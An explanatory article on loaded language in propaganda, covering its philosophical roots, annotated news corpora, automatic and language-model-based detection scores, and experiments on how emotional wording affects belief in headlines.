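# Loaded language in propaganda and its insertion by language models

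## What loaded language is

Loaded language is wording with strong positive or negative emotional implications, used to influence an audience. "Regime" and "government" can refer to the same cabinet, and "weed" and "plant" to the same dandelion, but "regime" and "weed" also express disapproval. People who study propaganda have long worried about such words because they can lead readers to approve or condemn something before seeing any reason to. The worry has grown since language models, the programs behind chatbots, became able to rewrite a news report in almost any tone. The two main questions are how loaded words affect readers when the facts stay the same, and how far language models can add such words to accurate text.

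### Descriptive and evaluative meaning

The standard account comes from *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, a 1937 paper in which the American philosopher Charles Stevenson tried to work out what the word "good" means. He separated two purposes that people have when they speak. Someone who remarks that hydrogen is the lightest known gas usually wants only to pass on a belief, which Stevenson called the descriptive use of words. Someone who swears at a cut finger, or urges a crowd to act, is using words dynamically, to vent a feeling or try to produce one. The dynamic use depends on the speaker's purpose and changes with the occasion. For example, "I am loaded down with work" may be news, a hint to a visitor or a bid for sympathy.

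Emotive meaning is different, because it stays with the word. Stevenson defined it as a tendency, built up through the history of a word's use, to produce feelings in people, and described it as an "aura of feeling". His example is a Miss Jones, aged 59. A man in company refers to her, without thinking, as an "old maid". He means no harm, but she takes it as contempt. Had he said "elderly spinster" he would have conveyed the same facts at less risk, and Stevenson held that the two phrases differ only in emotive meaning. (Both sound rude now, which rather supports his view that the charge comes from a history of use.)

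The man in the story insulted someone without meaning to. Likewise, a loaded word is just as loaded when a language model produces it as when a propagandist chooses it on purpose.

Descriptive meaning is what a word conveys about how things are, and evaluative meaning is the approval or disapproval it expresses. Stevenson's "emotive meaning" also includes other feelings, but approval and disapproval matter most in propaganda. Stevenson thought that almost every word in a natural language has both descriptive and emotive meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of "courageous", which describes someone as acting in spite of fear and also expresses admiration for doing so.

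A word is loaded when it carries an emotional charge independent of the thing it refers to. "War" upsets people because wars are terrible, whereas "beast" is harsher than "animal" even when both refer to the same creature. In *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, a critical review of Fabrizio Macagno and Douglas Walton's book of the same title, Curtis (2014) recalls that Stevenson distinguished these as dependent and independent charges. *Loaded Words*, on Curtis's website The Fallacy Files, draws much the same distinction. It treats "mother" and "war" as emotive but not loaded because they are simply the accurate words, and "weed" as loaded because it adds disapproval to the idea of a plant.

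Bertrand Russell illustrated the contrast with a mock conjugation on the BBC radio programme *The Brains Trust* in 1948: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool." All three phrases describe stubbornness, but the wording gets harsher from the speaker to the listener to the third person. Others have added to the series. In one later version, the speaker has "reconsidered the matter", the listener has had a change of mind, and the third person "has gone back on his word".

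The facts change slightly with the wording, although the joke depends on their staying the same. Nobody can go back on his word without having given it, so the "he" version adds a broken promise. "Fool" also describes intelligence, which "firm" does not. Charged synonyms often add a small fact like this, and anyone measuring the effect of the charge alone has to watch for it.

### From the seven devices to a working definition

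Propaganda analysts approached the same words more practically. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) listed seven devices: name calling, glittering generalities, transfer, testimonial, plain folks, card stacking and band wagon. Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University, ran the new American institute with money from the department-store magnate Edward Filene. The article was unsigned, but Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, traces it to Miller's lectures.

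Loaded language falls under two of the headings on the list, though the list doesn't use that term. In name calling, the propagandist gives "bad names" (heretic, red, rabble-rouser) to whatever he wants people to reject. In glittering generalities, he attaches "virtue words" such as freedom, honor and progress to whatever he wants them to accept. Miller faulted both for leading people to form a judgment without examining the evidence. He objected to propagandists working on people's emotions without their knowledge, even in a good cause, but not to emotion itself, which the article calls an essential part of life.

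The list caught on at once. Sproule cites an estimate that a million schoolchildren were using the institute's approach within a few years, and reports that pupils at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". Social scientists were less enthusiastic, because the categories overlapped too much to be a good basis for counting, and experimenters found that learning the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing attitudes. As war approached, the columnist Max Lerner accused the institute of spreading a "universal skepticism" that helped Hitler. Interest has since revived, and Bauer's *Glittering Generalities* (2024) compares the present wave of disinformation research with the work of those years. In current usage, a propaganda technique is a recurring rhetorical device that a reader can mark in a text, but the categories still overlap,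 so the reader has to decide where one technique stops and the next begins.

In *Politics and the English Language*, Orwell (1946) observed, from reading rather than measurement, that some political words had lost their descriptive meaning but still expressed approval or disapproval. He wrote that "fascism" now meant only "something not desirable", and that "democratic" had become a compliment, so defenders of every sort of regime claimed it and resisted any definition that might take it away from them. Stevenson had described the mechanism two years earlier, in a passage that Curtis quotes. He called it "inertia", meaning that a word can continue to express praise after the description that first earned the praise has changed.

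Orwell also observed that words can mislead because they are calm. In his example, officials use the word "pacification" for bombing villages from the air, driving out the inhabitants and machine-gunning the cattle. Removing emotional language from a text therefore does not guarantee that it is accurate.

Computer scientists who build programs to find propaganda needed a definition short enough to give to annotators. They define loaded language as words or phrases with strong emotional implications, positive or negative, used to influence an audience, and they credit this definition to *A Rulebook for Arguments*, a student textbook by Anthony Weston. One widely used scheme includes loaded language among its eighteen propaganda techniques. The phrase "used to influence" refers to a purpose, but annotators have only the words in front of them, so they can judge something close to Stevenson's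 emotive meaning and have to guess at the purpose. Weston's own advice to students was narrower. He told them to avoid language "whose only function is to sway the emotions", which leaves out many words that also report something.

### Three kinds of added word

An emotion-triggering term is a word, very often an adjective or an adverb, that carries the emotional charge of a passage. For example, the invented sentence "The town council approved a rise in library fines, from 10p to 15p a day" is true if the council voted for that change and false if it did not. Putting "shameful" before "rise" would add an emotional charge to the same facts.

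The word "shameful" in "a shameful rise" gives a reader nothing further to check, because the council's minutes and the notice on the library door are the same either way. Macagno and Walton (2019), in *Emotive Meaning in Political Argumentation*, class "horrible", "terrible" and "disgusting" as purely evaluative adjectives, which assess a thing through the emotion that the speaker is encouraging. "Shameful" belongs with them. Philosophers who believe in moral facts would say that the word changes the sentence's truth conditions, because the sentence is now false if the rise is not shameful, but even they would agree that the word adds no new event to the report.

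"A massive rise" is harder to classify. The size of a rise is a matter of fact, but there is no agreed point at which it becomes massive, and the same rise can sound large as fifty per cent and small as five pence. The word rules out very small rises, but it mainly adds emphasis. A reader can discount it when the sentence also gives the figures, but without them the reader has nothing else to go on. Some intensifiers, such as "absolutely" in "absolutely shameful", add emphasis but nothing that anyone could check.

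The sentence with "an illegal rise" is true only if the council voted for the rise and some statute or by-law forbade it. If the council had the right to set its fines, the original sentence is true and the new one is false. Macagno and Walton treat "illegitimate" and "lying" as words of this type. Such words refer to a state of affairs that people commonly condemn, and the condemnation comes from the culture, not from the definition. "Illegal" may well harm the council more than "shameful" or "massive" would, and it is the only one of the three that a lawyer could refute.

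| Added word | What it mainly adds | Would a new fact have to hold? |
|---|---|---|
| shameful | a verdict | No |
| massive | emphasis, and a vague claim about size | Slightly |
| illegal | a claim about the law, which brings a verdict with it | Yes |

The difference matters for research. Inserting "shameful" into an accurate report leaves its checkable statements unchanged, while inserting "illegal" adds a new claim that may be false. An experiment that treats the two alike will mix the effect of tone with the effect of misinformation. Word lists cannot fully separate the two types, because a word's type can depend on its context. "Criminal" is a term of abuse in "a criminal waste of money" but a factual description in "a criminal conviction". Verbs can also add claims. Writing that a council "rammed through" the rise implies that it skipped parts of the proper procedure.

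### Neighbouring techniques

Name-calling pins a label on a person, a group or an idea. "The clowns on the council" is name-calling, while "a shameful rise" is loaded language without name-calling. A charged adjective aimed at a person is both. Propaganda Critic's *Name-calling*, for example, counts calling a politician who wants to cut budgets "stingy" rather than "thrifty" as a subtler form of name-calling. One of the institute's test questions, which the site reprints, works for either technique: leaving the name out, what are the merits of the idea?

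Exaggeration misrepresents the scale of the facts. Quintilian, the Roman teacher of rhetoric, noticed that an orator can turn a beating into a murder, or a wound into a mere hurt, by the choice of verb. Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, use his examples to show that reclassifying an act changes how people judge it. But a loaded word need not be false, whereas it is false to say that a man who is still alive was "murdered". "Massive" could be either exaggeration or loaded language, so two careful annotators could disagree about it.

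An appeal to fear argues from a threatened outcome, and it can do so without loaded words, as in "If the fines go up, readers will stop coming and the branch will close." Charged wording might make the threat more vivid, but the threat would remain if an editor removed that wording.

Framing is the broadest of these related concepts, since it includes both loaded language and the choice of which details to mention. Macagno and Walton borrow an example from the scholar Edward Schiappa, in which one event is described in four ways: somebody is cutting down a tree, a cylindrical organic object is rotating from the vertical to the horizontal, somebody is murdering a tree, or a mean old man is cutting down a nice shady tree. They hold that the facts are the same in every version, though only the last mentions anybody's age or any shade. The second version contains no charged word but still keeps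 the reader from caring about the tree.

### Whether charged words are always a fault

If Stevenson was right that nearly all words carry some charge, a writer who strikes out a charged word will usually have to replace it with another charged word. The teaching site News Literacy Matters cites Naomi Hunt, who edited a glossary of contentious terms for the International Press Institute, as holding that no language is entirely objective. Her example is "caught in the crossfire", which implies that nobody meant to kill the victim. The American broadcaster NPR tells its reporters to write that politicians want to "overhaul" the tax system rather than "reform" it, because whether a change counts as reform depends on one's point of view. Its handbook describes "overhaul" only as "less-charged". Even if no adjective is perfectly neutral, "large" is less slanted than "shameful", and such a difference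 of degree is enough for most purposes.

Macagno and Walton conclude in their 2010 paper that charged words are often reasonable and even necessary. People cannot argue about values without terms that express them, and a report that called a massacre "a number of deaths" would be worse for its restraint. Macagno and Walton treat an emotive word as a compressed argument. Someone who says "Bob is a bloody criminal" assumes that Bob did something, such as killing John, and that doing it was bad, and a listener can challenge either assumption. The speaker commits a fallacy by using the word to block that challenge or to hide the need for one. In an example they take from Cicero, an accuser dwells on how scandalous it is that a man as inactive as Ulysses killed Ajax, the bravest of men, when the dispute is over whether Ulysses killed him.

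Curtis is not persuaded. Emotion seems to him logically irrelevant, because heated wording doesn't change whether an argument is valid. Except in emergencies, he thinks, emotive language treats adults like children or animals, to be managed without reasons, even when the feeling is justified. Still, he finds a plausible account of the fault in the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote of "question-begging epithets". On Bentham's account, a charged name implicitly adds a second proposition to the sentence, that the thing deserves praise or blame, and that proposition usually needs proof. Curtis adds that the fault arises only when someone who owes an argument uses the word instead of giving one. This leaves him closer to Macagno and Walton than the tone of his review suggests, since both sides find the fault in an evaluation that the speaker has not supported. They still disagree about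 whether emotive wording adds anything to an evaluation that has been supported.

An article that reports a court ruling against the library's new fines can then call them illegal. A columnist who shows that the fines fall mostly on children, and that the council spent the proceeds on a banquet, has given grounds for a word like "shameful". In a two-line news item, the same adjective would have no support. Whether a loaded word is objectionable therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as the word itself, and readers can't judge it from a single sentence.

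"Supported" has to mean something weaker than "proved", though. Stevenson imagined two people arguing over whether a public dole would be good. They might agree on all of its consequences and still disagree, because one is sympathetic and the other is cold. If people could fairly state only the evaluations they could prove from facts, every evaluation would be a fault. A critic can fairly ask only for grounds on the page that a reader could weigh and, if need be, reject.

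The Fallacy Files recommends replacing evaluative words with plainer ones to see what remains. In its example, a sentence from a newspaper column about a court and a prosecutor, "flinched" becomes "refused", "betray" becomes "reveal" and "runaway" becomes "independent". This is a good habit, but it is less neutral than it looks. A runaway prosecutor is out of control and an independent one is not, so the rewrite drops an accusation as well as the emotional tone. Removing loaded words can therefore change what a text claims, as adding them can.

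Curtis questions whether charged words move people, which most of this debate assumes. He points out that they may have little effect or may backfire, and he suspects that advertisers and professional propagandists exaggerate the power of such words because they sell persuasion. He regards whether the words work as a question for experimental psychology.

### How a language model picks a word

A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For illustration, after "The town council approved a", the word "new" might have a probability of 10 per cent and "shameful" a few thousandths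 of a per cent. If the preceding paragraphs read like an angry column, "shameful" becomes much more likely. Developers train chat models further to follow instructions, which also changes the probabilities, as does a user's request for a calm or furious version. The procedure has no separate stages for facts and tone. The same calculation gives the probabilities of "shameful", "massive" and "illegal" before "rise", regardless of how each word would affect the truth of the sentence.

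## How often it appears in news, and how reliably it can be spotted

Counting loaded language requires someone to read whole articles and mark every charged phrase. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes the first large effort of this kind, in which professional annotators marked eighteen propaganda techniques, including loaded language, in 451 English-language articles from 48 news outlets. The resulting Propaganda Techniques Corpus is still the main source of figures on loaded language in news, and many programs that detect loaded language were trained on it.

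### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

Earlier researchers had usually labelled whole outlets, so every article from a propagandistic site counted as propaganda. This is crude, because such sites also run straight news, and respectable papers sometimes print slanted pieces. Da San Martino and colleagues wanted to label the exact phrases instead. They first considered recruiting annotators from the general public, but in early trials people rarely recognised propaganda that agreed with their own beliefs. They then hired A Data Pro, a company of professional annotators.

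Four annotators worked in two pairs, and each pair covered about 220 articles. The members of a pair marked the same articles separately, then met a third person, the consolidator, to settle a final version. The work took 395 hours. The team left out card stacking, one of the seven devices on the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' list, because annotators had to judge every technique from the article alone, and spotting card stacking would have required other sources. An article that misleads by omission can therefore receive few marks or none.

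The final version contains 7,485 spans, which are the exact stretches of text that annotators marked as instances of a technique. Loaded language accounts for 2,547 of them, about a third, and name-calling is second with 1,294. Loaded spans average 24 characters, or a few words, compared with 47 characters for all techniques. The published examples include a lawmaker's "childish shouting" and "a worldwide storm of outrage". The average article has between five and six loaded phrases, or roughly one every 160 words.

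Yu, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles*, split the same articles into sentences and kept one label for each. Loaded language was the label for 303 of the 3,967 sentences in their test set, or under 8 per cent. They also found that 31 per cent of the articles used some propaganda technique in the headline, which is the only part many people read.

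None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary newspapers, because 372 of the 451 articles came from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that profiles news outlets, had classed as propagandistic. Freedom Outpost alone supplied 133 of them. Using these outlets was a sensible way to collect plenty of examples, but it must have raised the count, and the published totals combine them with the rest.

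The count also covers only wording. Trained annotators judged the 2,547 spans to be emotionally charged, but they could only guess at a writer's purpose, and the project did not ask readers how they reacted. Some of the phrases may have been accidental or had no effect on readers.

Loaded language is also the most common technique in later collections from very different sources. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes 9,557 posts from Ukrainian news and political channels on the messaging service Telegram. Media experts found loaded language in 4,932 of the posts, just over half, while the next most common technique, cherry-picking, appeared in 1,280. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) covers Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram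 posts. There, loaded language made up 1,110 of 7,412 spans of text, or 15 per cent. The percentages are hard to compare because the first team counted posts, while the second counted spans, used a longer list of 25 techniques and deliberately chose heated topics.

### How far annotators agree

Two people marking the same article can disagree about whether a phrase is charged, where it begins and ends, and which technique it belongs to. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual agreement statistics don't fit this case because they require a fixed list of items to judge, and here each annotator decides how many items there are.

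Da San Martino and colleagues used a score called gamma (γ). The calculation starts by pairing up the two annotators' spans in the way that fits best. It then adds up the "disorder", meaning how far the paired spans differ in position and label, with a penalty for any span that has no partner. Finally it compares that total with the disorder that chance would produce:

γ = 1 − (observed disorder ÷ disorder expected by chance)

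Identical annotations score 1. Annotations that match no better than chance score about 0, and worse ones go below it.

When the annotators worked separately, the two pairs had gamma agreement scores of 0.30 and 0.34 for position alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the labels also had to match. Gamma is a strict measure, but the team had still called similar values low in an earlier trial. After the meetings with the consolidators, the scores rose to 0.42–0.76 for position alone and 0.39–0.74 with labels.

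The second set of figures compares each annotator's work with the final version, which that annotator had helped to write. These figures therefore measure how much of each person's work was kept after discussion, not how well two people agreed. The lower figures are the better guide to whether two new annotators would mark the same phrases, and they suggest that they often would not.

The annotators seldom labelled the same phrase differently, as agreement scores fall only slightly when the labels must also match. Most disagreements were over phrases that only one of them had marked. In the first round, 11,122 spans were marked by only one annotator, and the final version kept 5,921 (53 per cent) of them. It kept 70 per cent of such spans from one annotator and 31 per cent from another. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that nearly four in five of the final spans were at first missed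 by one of the two annotators. A different team could well have reached a total quite different from 2,547.

Low agreement also affects the programs. Developers train and score them against the final labels, so a program that marks a phrase the consolidator rejected is counted as wrong, even if one of the two professionals also marked it. Agreement is low in more recent projects too. In *ProBel*, a large collection of Arabic and English texts (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), the gamma between individual annotators and the final labels is 0.535 for English and 0.546 for Arabic.

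### Finding a phrase and naming it

In 2020 SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing competitions, held a public contest on an enlarged version of the corpus. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, split the work into two tasks because programs in an earlier contest had to do everything at once, and the best of them scored only about 0.25 out of 1.

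In span identification, a program receives an article and must mark the stretches of text that contain any propaganda technique, without saying which. In technique classification, it receives an article in which people have already marked a stretch of text, and must name the technique used there. The organisers merged or dropped the rarest techniques, leaving fourteen to choose from.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of a program's marks that are right, and recall is the share of the annotators' marks that the program finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a program cannot do well by marking everything or by marking only the safest cases. Spans that partly match earn partial credit. If an annotator marks "truly shameful" and the program marks only "shameful", precision is 1 because everything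 the program marked lies inside the annotator's span. Recall is 0.57 because the program covered 8 of the 14 characters, which gives an F1 of 0.73.

The best entry in span identification scored 0.52, with precision of 0.57 and recall of 0.47. In technique classification, the winner scored 0.62 overall and 0.77 on loaded language, its best result for any technique. The organisers later issued corrected figures after finding a bug in their scoring software, but the ranking hardly changed. The score on loaded language is high partly because the technique is common and its spans are short. On the practice articles, a simple baseline that used only the length of each span still scored 0.41 on it.

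The 0.77 applies only to spans that people had already found. Someone with an unmarked article must first find the spans, and results on that step were weaker.

### Language models as detectors

Nearly all the leading entries in the 2020 contest used fairly small language models, such as RoBERTa, that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples, in this case the annotated articles. A chat model is easier to use, since anyone can give it the definitions and ask, but early results were disappointing. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda? (2025)* compared several chat models, including GPT-4, with the RoBERTa systems from the contest, and none did better. It also suggests that the chat models may have found real instances that the annotators missed. That is quite plausible, given how many instances the annotators missed that their colleagues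 had marked, but people would have to check the models' answers to find out.

Kasner and colleagues gave six newer models the instructions written for human annotators. Across three marking tasks, one of which used the 2019 propaganda articles, the models agreed only moderately with people.

Models have since scored much higher on an easier task. In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) gave models from five companies whole articles from the 2020 contest and asked which of the fourteen techniques each article contained. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both reached an F1 of 0.95 on loaded language. But the models only had to say whether an article contained a loaded phrase anywhere. The average article has several such phrases, so most articles probably contain at least one, and a program that always answered yes would also score well.

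The models in the same study seem to flag too much. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a recall of 0.78 over all techniques but a precision of 0.54, so nearly half of the techniques it named were ones the annotators had not marked. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain its choices, its recall rose to 0.95 and its precision fell to 0.37. They describe their best overall score, 0.64, as an advance on the 2020 contest, but the two are only loosely comparable because the 2020 programs labeled single phrases.

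Propaganda is harder to detect in shorter texts. Kmainasi and colleagues asked models whether a single English sentence or post contained any propaganda technique. They scored the answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", where a coin toss would score 0.47. GPT-5 scored 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.67, while a much smaller open model that the team had fine-tuned on the annotated texts scored 0.74. Newer chat models may have closed that gap, though part of the small model's lead probably comes from having learned what these particular annotators counted as propaganda, which a list of definitions cannot fully convey. Partly for this reason, fine-tuned detectors remain in use. *When Agents Persuade (2026)*, an audit of chat models, relies on a set with an average F1 of 0.82 over six techniques.

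Contests in other languages have produced similar results. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) tested programs on paragraphs in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish, Russian and Slovene. In deciding whether a paragraph contained any technique, the best entries scored between 0.86 and 0.96. Three-quarters of the Russian paragraphs contained a technique, so a program that always answered yes would have scored about 0.86, almost as high as the best entry's 0.87. The Slovene result is stronger, because under a third of the paragraphs contained a technique and the best entry still scored 0.86.

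One of the most successful teams used GPT-4 to write a neutral version of each training text with the same meaning, so that its detector could learn to separate style from content. But no entry in any language scored above 0.5 at naming the techniques. The organisers judged performance "still below usable levels" even for the easier techniques, which included loaded language.

In the Ukrainian contest, programs had to mark the manipulative parts of Telegram posts. The winner scored 0.64, higher than the 0.52 from 2020, but the texts and scoring rules were different, so the gap does not measure how much detectors have improved.

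For loaded language on its own, the scores depend heavily on what the program has to do:

| Question for the program | Texts | Source | F1 for loaded language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this article contain any? | English news | Creanga and colleagues | up to 0.95 |
| Which technique is in this marked phrase? | English news | Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020 | about 0.77 |
| Does this sentence contain any? | Polish debates | Piskorski and colleagues, 2026 | 0.59 |
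| Does this sentence contain any? | Bulgarian debates | Piskorski and colleagues, 2026 | 0.42 |
| Does this sentence contain any? | Russian Telegram posts | Piskorski and colleagues, 2026 | 0.17 |

Differences in language and training data also matter. The Russian program was trained on only about half as many sentences as the Polish one. A program in 2026 can usually detect that a heated article contains loaded language, and can often name the technique when given the phrase. It is much less reliable at marking the same phrases as a trained annotator, partly because annotators don't mark the same phrases as each other.

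### Typical mistakes

The 2019 annotators marked propaganda techniques even inside quoted and reported speech. One of their examples is a slogan that a politician had tweeted, and another comes from a passage about someone "dismissing the protesters as lefties". A program that learns from such examples will mark quotations too. If a newspaper accurately reports that the mayor called the new library fines "a disgrace", the program could mark the phrase even though it is the mayor's. That is reasonable for measuring how many charged words reach the reader, but unfair to the reporter when judging the newspaper's own language.

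*MABPD (2026)* describes the same confusion in a related system, in which several language-model agents debate whether a news article is biased. The system wrongly flagged 288 of 4,121 articles as biased. Many of these were factual reports of partisan events, flagged for their strong framing even though the reporter's own voice was neutral.

Most of the other false alarms came from disaster reports and crime coverage. "The gunman killed four people" is upsetting because of what happened, and no calmer wording would be as exact. Yu and colleagues found that loaded language correlates strongly with words that express positive or negative sentiment. A program can therefore score fairly well by looking for such words, but it will also wrongly flag accurate accounts of terrible events. Their own program, which relied partly on sentiment, had a precision of 0.33 on loaded language, meaning that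 two-thirds of the sentences it flagged had some other label or none.

People have this difficulty too. In "a worldwide storm of outrage", "outrage" may simply describe how people in many countries reacted, while "storm" makes the description more vivid. An annotator who knows nothing about the event cannot tell how much of the phrase is description.

Business and sports pages routinely use dramatic words. Shares "plunge" and visiting teams "crush" their hosts, and regular readers hardly notice. A program that learned about charged words from political writing may well mark these words as loaded, sometimes rightly, since "plunged" exaggerates a fall of one per cent. The collections described here are mostly political, so their scores are a poor guide to how often programs mark such words. Systems seem to perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In the 2025 Slavic contest, systems that did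 well on parliamentary debates did worse on the Russian texts, which came from outside parliament, and Piskorski and colleagues concluded that what the systems had learned transferred badly.

Detectors also miss slanted articles whose wording is calm. The *MABPD* system overlooked 341 biased articles. Of the 100 checked by hand, 46 misled mainly by leaving something out, 32 by their choice of sources, and 22 by subtle framing of the facts. A program that looks for charged words would detect little in most of these articles, and it would also miss euphemisms such as Orwell's "pacification".

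## Experiments that change the wording and keep the facts

Curtis thought that experimental psychology should settle whether charged words move people. The obvious experiment is to show people some emotional news stories and some calm ones and see which they believe, but a researcher could not tell whether the words or the events had caused the result. Emotional stories usually differ from calm ones in their facts as well as their wording, not least because anyone inventing a story is free to invent an upsetting one.

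Rosenzweig, Bago and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,341 Facebook users in Nigeria about COVID-19 headlines. Feeling happy or surprised at the headlines was associated with greater belief in false headlines relative to true ones, and with more sharing of false headlines. The wording or the claim itself could have caused these feelings. Belief could also have caused them, since someone who believes that a cheap cure exists has a reason to be happy.

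Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 people about their current mood and then had them judge 20 real and fake headlines. People in a more emotional state, pleasant or unpleasant, believed more of the fake news and about the same amount of the real news. In four further experiments with 3,884 people, they induced some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines, and these participants believed fake stories more than the others did. The experiments are good evidence about the effect of a reader's frame of mind, but they can't show what a charged word does, because they changed how people approached the headlines and left the wording alone.

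To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter needs a charged and a plain version of the same claim and must randomly assign each reader to one of them. Any systematic difference in belief then comes from the wording, as long as the charged version adds no new facts.

### Paired headlines

For the first two studies in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (2025), Phillips, Wang and colleagues took false stories that Snopes and other fact-checking organisations had investigated, and wrote an emotional and a plain version of each. An invented example is "Town council bans children under ten from library" and "Heartless town council bans innocent children under ten from library". In a pretest, other people rated how strongly each version made them feel. The researchers concede that the emotional words changed the claims "in some way", but say they took care to keep the core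 false claim.

They then ran three online experiments, the last of which reanalysed data that some of them had collected earlier. In all three, people believed the emotional version less, which the team had not expected.

| Study | Participants | Claims | Change in belief with emotional wording, no fact-check shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,005 | 3 false | −0.33 on a 5-point scale |
| 1b | 1,002 | 10 false | −0.36 on a 5-point scale |
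| 1c | 509 | 16 false, 16 true | −0.35 for false and −0.14 for true, on a 6-point scale |

Phillips and colleagues put the drop at 4.1, 9.8 and 7.5 per cent. The 4.1 looks too small beside the table, because a fall of 0.33 is at least 6.6 per cent of any score on a scale that stops at 5. That percentage probably also covers participants who saw a fact-check before answering, among whom the gap disappeared. The effect is modest on any of these figures, and it is the opposite of what most warnings about emotional language assume.

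The way Studies 1a and 1b measured belief could exaggerate the drop. They averaged participants' ratings of how true the claim was and how far they agreed with it, but someone could accept that the council had banned young children and still not agree that it was heartless. The two ratings were very closely correlated, so this probably matters little, and Study 1c found a similar drop when it asked only about accuracy. Still, a reader who rejects the adjective may rate the whole sentence lower, and neither question distinguishes this from doubt about the event.

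Study 1c is the most informative of the three because it included true headlines. Each participant saw 32 headlines, half of them true, and emotional wording was used in half of the true headlines and half of the false ones. Emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines 2.5 times as much as in true ones, so it increased truth discernment, which is how much more people believe true claims than false ones. Participants rated true headlines 1.79 points above false ones with plain wording and 2.00 points above them with emotional wording.

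That improvement depends on the mix of true and false headlines, as Phillips and colleagues point out. Emotional wording made people more accurate about false headlines and less accurate about true ones. On the figures from Study 1c, the gain and the loss would cancel out if about 29 per cent of headlines were false. Most people probably see a far smaller share of false news, so in ordinary reading the main harm of emotional wording may be that people doubt true reports. An honest reporter who writes "shameful" would lose some credibility with readers, though less than a liar would.

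Fact-checks reduced belief in the emotional headlines by less than they reduced belief in the plain versions, 41 per cent less in Study 1a and 32.9 per cent less in Study 1b. Readers already doubted the emotional headlines, so their ratings had less room to drop, and people who saw a fact-check ended up with low belief in either version. The smaller drop therefore does not show that emotion protects a falsehood against correction, which was close to what the team had set out to test.

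### Which part of the wording causes the doubt

Study 1b also tested whether readers' feelings caused the drop in belief. In five of its ten pairs, the emotional version had stirred clearly stronger negative feelings in the pretest than the plain one. In the other five it had not, although it also contained emotional words. If the feelings made people sceptical, belief should have dropped further in the pairs that stirred stronger feelings.

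Phillips and colleagues report in their results section that the drop was 66.6 per cent smaller for the strongly evocative pairs, but they write in their discussion that these pairs were, "if anything", associated with more scepticism. The coefficient they report is +0.16, against a negative overall effect, which means a smaller drop. The results section is therefore probably right and the discussion mistaken.

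If so, readers seem to be reacting to the look of the headline more than to their own distress. They may take emotional wording as a sign that the source is unreliable or, as Phillips and colleagues suggest, that the writer is poorly educated. Emotional wording might then have reduced belief less in the strongly evocative pairs because real distress raises belief a little, partly offsetting the suspicion. This is a fragile guess because, with five pairs in each group, the topics could account for the difference. One small point in its favour is that participants in a worse mood believed the false claims slightly more in both studies, though mood did not alter the effect of the wording.

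The effect also varied widely between claims. When the team combined the estimates for all 45 claims, emotional wording lowered believability by 0.22 points on average. About 89 per cent of the variation between claims reflected real differences rather than chance, and the standard deviation of those differences was about 0.27 points. If they follow a bell curve, emotional wording would make roughly one claim in five more believable. Nobody yet knows which claims those are. The topic might matter, or whether the headline blames somebody, but the team would need many more pairs to find out.

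The participants came from the paid online panels Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk and were not representative of the public. In the two studies for which the paper gives party affiliation, they leaned Democratic, but the effect of emotional wording did not differ by party. The text appeared without the pictures and personal stories that often accompany emotional appeals.

A more serious limit is that every study asked people whether a claim was true. Someone scrolling through a feed rarely faces that question, and emotional posts attract more likes and shares even though people trust them less when asked. Phillips and colleagues accept that wording might work differently when people aren't thinking about accuracy. They add that Martel and colleagues also asked about accuracy and found that emotion made discernment worse, so the question does not by itself make people distrust emotional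 wording. That is a fair reply, but the suspicion in the paired studies could still depend on being asked.

### Belief several weeks later

Participants in those studies gave their ratings within moments of reading. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters*. They put openers such as "Shocking!" or "Warning!" before health headlines and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This manipulation is unusually clean because "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain" makes the same claim about smoking as the headline without "Shocking!", whereas "heartless" adds a judgment that readers can dispute.

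*Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes the five experiments, all with Chinese participants. In the first, 503 people rated pandemic-related headlines, and those who saw the openers believed the headlines less. When participants returned 54 days later, they all saw the plain headlines, and belief had risen in those that had originally carried an opener. A repeat with general health headlines found the same pattern after two weeks.

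Zhou and colleagues explain this by the sleeper effect, an old idea in persuasion research. When a message comes with a reason to distrust it, which psychologists call a discounting cue, people reject the message at first. Later they remember the message but no longer connect it with the cue, and their belief rises. In these experiments the cue would be the word "Shocking!", which readers associate with poor journalism.

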